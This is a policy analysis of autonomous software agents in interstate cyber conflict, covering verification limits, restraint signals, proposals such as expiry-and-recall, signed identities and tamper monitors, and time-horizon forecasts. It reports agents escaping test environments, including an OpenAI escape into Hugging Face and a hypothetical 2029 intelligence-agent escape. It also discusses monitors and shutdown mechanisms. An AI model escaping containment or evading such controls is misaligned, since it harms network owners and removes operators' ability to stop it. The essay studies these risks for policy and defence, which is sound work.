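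The White House Accord on Super Intelligence concerns companies. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes it as a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor might prevent another escape like the one at OpenAI, but would not decide how an intelligence agency uses a model it has bought.

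The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact".

| Commitment | Who made it | Does it reach software agents used by states? |
|---|---|---|
| US-China statement, 2024 | Two presidents | Only if the agent would decide on a nuclear launch |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | The United States and more than 50 other states, without China or Russia | Yes, when armed forces use them |
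| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | About 60 states, without China | Yes, when armed forces use them |
| White House Accord, 2026 | AI companies and the American president | Only indirectly, through the companies that supply models |
| Manchester Compact, proposed 2026 | Nobody yet; it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use | Possibly, if the G20 includes military and intelligence use |

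European law leaves a similar gap. Csernatoni and Pawlak point out that the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

An older norm may matter more than any of these. In 2015 the UN's cyber experts recommended that states not conduct or knowingly support unlawful cyber activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure". The norm applies whether a person or an agent carries out the attack. But if a state's agent spread to a hospital's network and damaged it, the state could truthfully say it had not intended the damage.

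### Why inspectors cannot simply count agents

Nuclear arms control works partly because inspectors can count missiles, which are large, hard to copy and of little use for anything else. If two states banned agents that attack power grids, inspectors visiting a military cyber command may find nothing because an officer copied the banned agent to a portable drive that morning and deleted the original.

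An agent that inspectors find may be one the state uses to test its own power companies for weaknesses. The same model and tools could attack a foreign grid if somebody changed the instructions, so an illegal agent might differ from a legal one by only a sentence in its instructions.

The inspectors would have to read the agent's instructions and the records of its past work to judge what it is for. They would learn which software flaws the state knows about and which foreign networks it has entered. A rival could then fix the flaws and remove the intruder, even if the state had kept every promise. The inspected state could therefore lose most of its cyber capability in an inspection thorough enough to reassure the rival.

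Cryptography can slightly reduce how much a state must reveal. Each night, a state could calculate a hash of its agents' records, a short code that would change if anyone altered them, and deposit only the hash with a neutral body. After an incident, the state could show the neutral body that day's records, and the body would recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody had changed them since the deposit. This would help an accused government show what its registered agents did that day, but it could not prove that the government had no unregistered ones.

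### What other states might observe instead

Limits on **targets** are the easiest to check, because the victim can do the checking. If a state breaks a promise to stay out of a rival's power grid, the violation happens on systems the rival controls. A single hidden intrusion could still easily be missed, but a large campaign is more likely to be exposed. Suppose that defenders find one intruder in ten and correctly identify the responsible state half the time. Each violation then has a 5 per cent chance of exposure, and twenty violations have a 64 per cent chance of at least one exposure (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64).

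**Incident reports** would reveal some accidents that victims had missed or misunderstood. A government could promise to tell another within a day when one of its agents, or a company's, had entered that country's networks by mistake. OpenAI took nine days just to recognise its own agents, so this rule would work only if developers also had to keep usable records. Governments would also hesitate to report an escaped military agent if they expected the victim to punish an accident as harshly as a deliberate attack.

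**Computing power** is visible because large data centres need buildings, chips and a lot of electricity. Monitoring it would help inspectors detect the development of a new model more than the use of an existing one. The fastest successful attack on the AI Security Institute's hardest test network used about $50 of computing. If an hour on one AI chip costs $2, that is 25 chip-hours, or about 0.001 per cent of the 2.4 million chip-hours that a data centre with 100,000 chips supplies in a day. Inspectors who monitored only the total would not notice the attack, and a state could run an open-weight model on a much smaller cluster.

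Approval procedures can be public even when operations are secret. A government could publish a rule that only a minister may authorise an agent to damage a foreign network, and let a committee of its parliament check the records. Foreign governments would still have to trust that committee, but a government that had published the rule would find it harder to blame a junior officer after an attack.

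### How a state can show that it is holding back

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a larger version of this problem, which is how the United States could reassure rivals who fear that it will use very powerful AI to destroy them as independent countries. Such a rival might start a war to prevent this, even if the American advantage it feared never appeared.

One answer is a costly signal, which changes a state's incentives or reveals its intentions because an insincere state would not want to accept the consequences. A public promise is an example if breaking it would damage the state's reputation. Political scientists call this "tying hands". The promise is credible only if this damage would outweigh what even an aggressive government would gain by breaking it.

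Patell and Guest identify two reasons this may fail. The first, the power shift problem, is that AI might make a state so strong that it no longer cares much about its reputation. The second, the type shift problem, is that a sincere government may promise restraint and then lose an election, or its leaders may become more ambitious once they have the power.

A stronger method is a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes the feared attack very difficult or impossible. Such guarantees are hard to give with software, because a state that deletes an agent can build or copy another. A state could give a partial guarantee by reporting a zero-day to the software's maker. Once users install the fix, the state cannot use that flaw against them. Rivals can check that the fix is real, but not how many other zero-days the state has kept.

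However, a rival may not need complete reassurance. Suppose it would start a preventive war if it saw more than a 10 per cent chance that the United States would destroy it. It thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would use it to destroy the rival. Together, these give a 15 per cent chance of destruction (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5). If signals of restraint lower that last chance to 30 per cent, the total falls to 9 per cent and the rival waits. Patell and Guest make this argument in general terms, and add that restraint may need to last only until the rival expects to have caught up.

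Concern for reputation is better at holding states to limits on most uses of software agents than on the most extreme ones. A hacked power company rarely threatens a country's survival, so a state gains less by breaking its word, and the possible damage to its reputation is more likely to outweigh the gain.

### The main proposals

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) wants states to confirm that norms against attacking critical infrastructure, civilian targets and nuclear command systems also apply to highly autonomous agents. Under its proposal, high-risk attacks would need approval from the top of government and a written risk assessment. Csernatoni and Pawlak want the European Union to campaign for similar red lines, including one against attacking hospitals, and for political approval of high-risk uses.

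Dubber and Lazar propose measures that depend less on promises. They want states to prevent rogue actors from getting military agents, to research ways to disable an escaped agent, and to keep manual backups for essential services.

| Proposal | Who must act | What it restricts | How cheating would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected targets | States | Attacks on essential services and nuclear command | The victim finds the intruder and identifies the state |
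| Political approval | Heads of government or ministers | Attacks that officers launch by themselves | Usually only through a leak or an inquiry |
| Crisis hotline | Pairs of rival states | Nothing; it corrects misunderstandings | A state does not answer, or its answer proves false |
| Expiry and recall | Militaries and developers | How long an agent can run | The agent is still active after its end date |
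| Identification | Developers and organisations that run agents | Anonymous agents | An agent has no valid identity, though its owner stays unknown |
| Control of access | AI, cloud and payment companies | Services for hostile users | Unusual use, payments or stolen accounts |
| Manual backups | Governments and utilities | Nothing; they limit the damage | No need to check another state |

A ban on attacking **protected targets** would work best if it covered every attack, not just autonomous ones. A victim can see that its hospital's computers have failed, but not whether an officer approved the attack. If states banned only autonomous attacks, a state that broke the ban could claim that an officer had approved the attack.

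Nuclear command is harder to protect by agreement than hospitals are, because spying on it may look like preparation for an attack. An effective ban would therefore have to cover spying, but states may refuse to give it up because they want warning of a rival's plans. Some satellites also serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Their owner could tell rivals which ones to avoid, but the list would also help anyone planning an attack.

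**A hotline** is useful only if the person who answers it knows, or can find out, what happened. The UN already has a directory of points of contact for cyber incidents. In the earlier example of an agent that entered a foreign ministry, an official could have called at once, but the accused government did not yet know about the company's test. A call would be more useful if the ministry could send a hash of the agent's files for the other government to compare with a register of its own agents. Confirming a match would expose a secret operation, so a government would probably do so only after an accident that might otherwise lead to war.

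An agent with an **expiry date** stops by itself, even if its operators have lost contact with it, whereas **recall** needs a working connection. A state could combine them by making the agent stop unless it receives a signed renewal every 24 hours. An escaped copy would then run for at most a day, provided that nobody had removed the rule and the copy obeyed it. However, an enemy could disable the agent by blocking the renewal message, and each message gives defenders a chance to detect the agent.

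IAPS also suggests a separate monitor that checks an agent for tampering or changed goals and can trigger a shutdown. It considers many such safeguards immature.

**Identification** could use the kind of digital signature that already lets a browser check a bank's website. The organisation that runs an agent would register a public key, and the agent would sign its messages with the matching private key. Csernatoni and Pawlak mention identities of this kind alongside records that others can audit. A spy agency would not sign its work, but signatures would let a defender recognise honestly run agents and quickly rule out, say, a foreign company's security scanner.

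Defensive agents need limits too, because they may act on foreign networks. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) propose that people set bounds on the agents' autonomy, with explicit thresholds for involving a person as a situation escalates.

**Controlling access** to computing power and financial services would work better against criminals and escaped agents than against major powers. IAPS wants providers of both to check who their customers are, even when the customer is an agent. A state with its own data centres and an open-weight model could avoid most of these checks.

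### Does restraint only disadvantage those who keep their word?

Sceptics argue that a law-abiding state would keep these rules while its rivals secretly ignored them. If war came, the enemy would already be inside the law-abiding state's networks, but that state would have no access to the enemy's. Dubber and Lazar give this worry some support, since they expect states to field such agents as soon as they can, even before fully testing them.

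The objection is stronger because compliance is hard to check. If each violation has only a 5 per cent chance of being exposed, the penalty must be more than 20 times the gain to deter a state that cares only about the expected result. Csernatoni and Pawlak therefore argue that international limits will work only if backed by credible deterrence, which Europe currently lacks.

But the objection applies much more to some limits than to others. A state that gives its agents an expiry date protects its own networks from an escaped copy, whatever its rivals do. Requiring a minister's approval also benefits the state if it stops an officer from starting an unwanted war. Manual controls at a power company work equally well whether a rival disrupts its systems by mistake or on purpose. States can adopt these measures alone and have less reason to cheat on them.

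Patell and Guest give a similar answer to the charge that restraint is a concession. They say restraint is meant to benefit the state that shows it, by making a preventive war less likely. They cite periods of the Cold War when the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability, even though other designs might have served it better in a war with the Soviet Union.

The objection is strongest against promises to leave particular targets alone. But a state that promises not to attack a power grid can keep its agents, so it could resume attacks if its rival cheated. It would be at a disadvantage until it regained access, which might take days for a poorly protected utility and years for a nuclear command network. Its ability to resume attacks also makes its promise less reassuring to the rival.

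## How can the long-run direction be anticipated?

Nobody can reliably say how software agents will change conflict between states over the next few decades. Forecasts of agents' technical ability a year or two ahead have been roughly right, though they have tended to be too low. Organisations have tended to adopt agents more slowly than forecast. Military effects are harder to predict than either ability or adoption, because they also depend on what rivals do. Governments can still decide in advance which signs would show which course events are taking.

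| Method | What it needs | What it gives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | Repeated measurements of the same thing | A date or quantity that follows from a stated assumption | Breaks in the trend, and anything nobody measures |
| Expert forecasts | People with a track record, and a question with a definite answer | Probabilities, even where there is little data | Mistakes that the experts share |
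| Scenarios | Knowledge of how the parts of a situation affect each other | A chain of events to plan for | How likely the chain is |
| Wargames | Players who resemble the real decision-makers | Misunderstandings and gaps in procedure | Real fear and real consequences |
| Historical analogy | Past cases that are similar in the ways that matter | Causes that planners might overlook | Whatever is new |
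| Warning indicators | Signs chosen beforehand that outsiders can observe | Early notice of a change | Whatever states keep secret |

### METR's time horizons

The best-known trend in this field is in the length of the tasks that agents can complete. The research group METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and measures or estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts, measured by the time the person would need, though the model itself may need only minutes.

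The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it had reached 27 hours by November 2026, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. If this continued, by late 2027 agents would complete tasks that take a person 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

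A slower trend would change the picture a great deal:

| Doubling time from November 2026 | Horizon in November 2027 | Horizon reaches a month of work (192 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | About 270 hours | September 2027 |
| 7 months | About 90 hours | July 2028 |
| 12 months | 54 hours | September 2029 |

AI progress could slow down or speed up. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and gets a reward for correct results. Developers have quickly increased the share of computing they spend on it, and they cannot keep multiplying that share for long. But AI may also speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions an earlier METR study which found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

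### How solid is the trend?

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, an error of that size would shift a forecast date by only about four months.

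The same proportional increase in task length does not always bring the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models had horizons between 2 and 30 minutes in 2024, so some of that year's apparent progress was probably easier than it looked. Difficulty increases more regularly with length for longer tasks.

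A different problem with longer tasks is that few people have done them. In the January 2026 version of its tests, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Having two people try each of 50 tasks that take 270 hours would take 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work, so the trend may continue after it has become too expensive to measure.

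### Why longer tasks do not translate directly into military effect

Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and models learn such tasks fastest. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's November update included some of these harder-to-check tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues report that models improved on them too, but from a low level. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

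Results from ordinary work support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data on how OpenAI and Google use models internally. At 80 per cent reliability, extrapolating METR's chart gave task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, but that alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

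An agent can immediately check the results of some steps in hacking, such as whether a password works. This helps explain agents' rapid progress on the AI Security Institute's test networks. But an agent cannot immediately tell whether a security team has noticed it, or whether a blackout would make a government concede.

**Real opponents** also react. METR's tasks stay the same while the model works on them, but a ministry that suspects an intruder can change its passwords or set a trap. This makes reliability more important. GPT-5.2's time horizon was 6 hours and 34 minutes at 50 per cent reliability, but 55 minutes at 80 per cent. An attacker who can try again unnoticed may not mind failing half the time. But if an operation has five steps and allows one attempt at each, an attacker with a 50 per cent chance at each step has a 3 per cent chance of completing all five. With an 80 per cent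 chance at each step, that rises to 33 per cent.

Institutions that are slow to approve new models use older ones. If a military needed 18 months to approve a model for its classified networks, horizons would double five times in that period at the current rate. The approved model's horizon would then be 1/32 as long as the newest model's. Criminals with no approval process could be ahead of the military.

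**Secrecy** could instead make the public trend understate what states can do. METR's figures cover models that the public can use. An intelligence service might have access to a stronger model, or have already run a long campaign that nobody has discovered.

### When could agents run whole campaigns?

In their IAPS report, Ee and colleagues used time horizons to estimate when an agent could run an entire cyber campaign against a well-defended network. They assumed this would require roughly a month of skilled work, about 192 hours, and calculated the date in two ways. The first calculation started from GPT-5.2's horizon on software tasks in December 2025 and used a doubling time of seven months. The second used the AI Security Institute's 2025 estimates for cyber tasks, a horizon of 1 hour and 20 minutes that doubled about every eight months.

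Measurements from 2026 would make both dates earlier. The institute estimated in February that cyber horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. That estimate was for 80 per cent reliability, so combining it with the older starting point gives only approximate dates.

| Type of task | IAPS estimate | Same method with 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Late 2028 | September 2027 |
| Cyber | Spring 2030 | Spring 2028 |

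Ee and colleagues call their dates a suggestive sketch. If a campaign needed six months of work instead of one, their range would move from 2028–2030 to 2030–2032. The tests don't measure several skills an agent needs, such as staying hidden for months and coordinating many copies. Because an agent needs these skills all at once, the slowest to develop would determine the date.

Some parts of a campaign take only hours or days. According to one set of figures, intruders take about 48 minutes on average to move from the first computer to another, 11 hours to try to take control of the whole network, and three days to remove data. A task horizon of 27 hours already covers the first two steps. Whole espionage campaigns last from months to years, partly because spies wait and watch, and a task horizon is a poor measure of an agent's ability to do that.

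### The record of past forecasts

METR published its trend in March 2025, but the trend can also be projected from mid-2024, when the best horizon was about 11 minutes. At METR's long-run rate, a doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached only about 3 hours by November 2026. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions a possible acceleration in 2024 to a doubling every four months, which would have given 28 hours, almost exactly the actual result. An accurate forecast therefore depended on choosing the right rate, and in 2024 there was little data with which to choose it.

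In 2025, many people expected agents to transform ordinary work within the year. Rickli and Knappe think the predictions of a "breakout year" were overstated, because many uses were still experimental and agents were less effective than promised. Forecasts for cyberattacks were more cautious. In November, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, called the timeline for AI-run operations unknown and advised governments to set up a decision-making process without waiting for a timeline. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed the campaign in which its agent had done most of the work. The advice was sound, although a forecast without a date doesn't help a government decide how urgently to act.

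In early 2026, the International AI Safety Report found that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". According to TechInformed, their failures included issuing irrelevant commands, losing track of what they had done, and making simple errors from which they could not recover. The finding fairly described the evidence at the time, but as a forecast it was badly wrong by December. It had already been wrong in April, when a model first took over a 32-step test network.

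In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest software horizon at the end of the year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be below about 40. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, compared with about five for the best model that METR had measured when Cotra made the forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative. But the 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to the original median. The comparison is imperfect because METR had changed its tasks, and the March estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Still, the episode suggests that a single surprising model is weak evidence that a trend has changed.

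AI 2027, a widely read scenario from 2025, apparently overestimated the length of tasks that AI could complete. Naam calculates that its figures are more than 100 times those in OpenAI's and Google's internal data. Most forecasters seem too cautious if judged only by hacking tests, but not cautious enough if judged only by office work.

### Scenarios, wargames and analogies

Ee and colleagues describe a scenario set in 2029. American intelligence agencies test an agent that can hide in a network for months without contacting its operators. It escapes through a flaw in the test environment, and the agencies believe they have removed every copy. Months later, someone starts attacking cloud companies. Western researchers blame the Chinese military until Chinese researchers report that the attacker is targeting Chinese companies too. The American agencies recognise the methods but cannot tell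 the public.

Some of this scenario happened three years early, when OpenAI's agents left their test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. The rest did not happen, because OpenAI could switch the agents off. A detailed scenario is easy to remember, which makes it useful for planning but also makes its probability easy to overestimate. If a scenario has five steps and each has a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has only a 17 per cent chance (0.7^5 ≈ 0.17). Planners can still use this scenario to ask who would be allowed to tell China the truth, which matters even if the escape happens in some other way.

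In a pre-mortem, analysts imagine that a disaster has happened and ask which mistakes led to it. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, does this for a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It examines how particular mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack, sketches two hypothetical cases, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur.

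A prediction is falsifiable if some observable event would prove it wrong. Many forecasts about agents do not meet this standard. Rickli and Knappe cite a projection that AI will make 15 per cent of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, but there is no agreed way to count work decisions. The nine Belfer predictions concern how the first attack will happen, so they can be tested only after one occurs, and that single attack would test all nine together. They are also about terrorism rather than conflict between states, although a government that suffered such an attack would have to decide whether another state was behind it.

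Wargames show how people might respond. RAND ran its exercise about rogue agents four times, which is enough to reveal confusion over who should call whom, but too few to estimate probabilities. Even if all four groups had made the same choice, real officials might make it less than half the time, because a choice with a 47 per cent probability would still be made by all four groups about one time in twenty. The designers also decide beforehand what the agents can do, so a wargame cannot show whether such agents are possible. Games played only by language models are easy to repeat, but they give evidence about the models rather than about people.

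Predictions made by analogy depend heavily on the case chosen. A planner who thinks of nuclear weapons will expect a few powerful owners and look for ways to count what they have. One who thinks of computer worms will expect rapid spread and worry about repair. Ee and colleagues use the Morris worm. Within days of that incident, DARPA funded the first centre for coordinating responses to serious computer incidents, which makes it a good precedent for building an institution quickly after a shock. But the worm could not change its methods when defenders found a cure, so it is a poor guide to how long it would take to clean up after an autonomous agent.

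### What is likely to last

Some present features will probably remain in twenty years because they follow from the nature of software and of rivalry between states. A trained agent is easy to copy, though running each copy costs money, and it acts faster than people can review its actions. States that fear falling behind will keep building agents as long as their rivals might do the same.

Agents will also still need **computing power**, but the amount needed for a given ability falls quickly. Ee and colleagues estimate that the first agent able to run a whole campaign might need tens to hundreds of advanced AI chips. They cite research by Epoch AI that the computing power needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of two to three each year. If that continues, an agent that needs 100 chips at first would need 4 to 13 after three years. Controlling chips can therefore delay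 the spread of a new ability and will always limit how many copies somebody can run, but it cannot keep an old ability scarce.

Other features may not last. Agents leave conspicuous traces today, but attackers have good reason to train them to leave less conspicuous ones. The half-year lag between closed and open-weight models and China's lead in open-weight models both depend on a few companies' decisions to publish their work. The large stock of old flaws in common software is finite, though new code adds to it. Agents' weakness at tasks that need judgement could last for decades or end with the next training method, and the evidence from 2026 is not enough to tell which. A treaty or military plan that relied on any of these features would need regular review.

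### Three long-run paths

On one path, **defence catches up**. Agents find and repair most flaws before attackers use them, and updates reach even small utilities within days. Attackers still have agents, but each break-in takes long, expensive work again. Anthropic's ledger of flaws in open-source software is one way to measure progress. Open-weight models catch up after about six months. To clear the ledger's backlog in that time, maintainers would have to fix more than 700 flaws a month instead of roughly 100, even if nobody reported new ones.

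Another path is **constant low-level conflict between agents**. Agents from many states enter the same networks, copy what they can and expel each other, while governments treat most of this as routine. This path would need the fewest changes from the situation in 2026. Just Security's article argues that states have powerful incentives to build more autonomous agents, and notes that Chinese operators used an American company's model despite the risk of exposure. The conflict could last for a long time if agents stayed out of nuclear command systems and had no authority to retaliate abroad. Hospitals and small companies would suffer much of the damage without being anyone's main target.

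On the last path, **decisions move to machines**, which can happen without any government announcing it. Officers still approve every strike or counterattack, but they receive more proposals and have less time to review them, until they almost never refuse. The formal rules may stay the same, so outsiders would have to watch how people apply them. Even a 99 per cent approval rate could mean either that the advice is excellent or that nobody checks it. A military could find out which by adding recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many its officers catch.

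| Path | Signs that would make it more likely | Signs that would make it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Defence catches up | Attackers exploit fewer flaws each month although agents improve; strong models fail against test networks with active defenders; old equipment at utilities gets replaced | The backlog of unfixed flaws grows; attackers regularly use new flaws within hours of a fix |
| Constant low-level conflict | Victims find several states' agents in one network; intruders return within days of removal; governments answer with sanctions and public accusations | A cyberattack leads to a military strike; rivals stay out of each other's power grids for years |
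| Decisions move to machines | Rules let agents damage foreign networks without approval; review time per target falls; utilities remove manual controls | Governments publish approval rules and let parliaments check the records; officers reject advice often and have time to explain why |

The paths can overlap. Large software companies might become very hard to attack while rural hospitals remain in permanent conflict with intruders. Years of fast attacks could also persuade a military to let its software agents retaliate.

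A sign is most useful if it is much more likely on one path than on the others. Suppose an analyst gives defence a 40 per cent chance of catching up. The analyst also judges that a year-long fall in the number of known exploited flaws is 60 per cent likely if defence is catching up and 20 per cent likely if it is not. If the number then falls for a year, the estimate should rise to 67 per cent (0.24 / 0.36). But if attackers had become better at hiding, the number might be just as likely to fall without defence catching up, and the estimate should then stay at 40 per cent. Analysts should therefore write down these likelihoods before the figures arrive, and compare several signs that no single change in attackers' behaviour could affect together.
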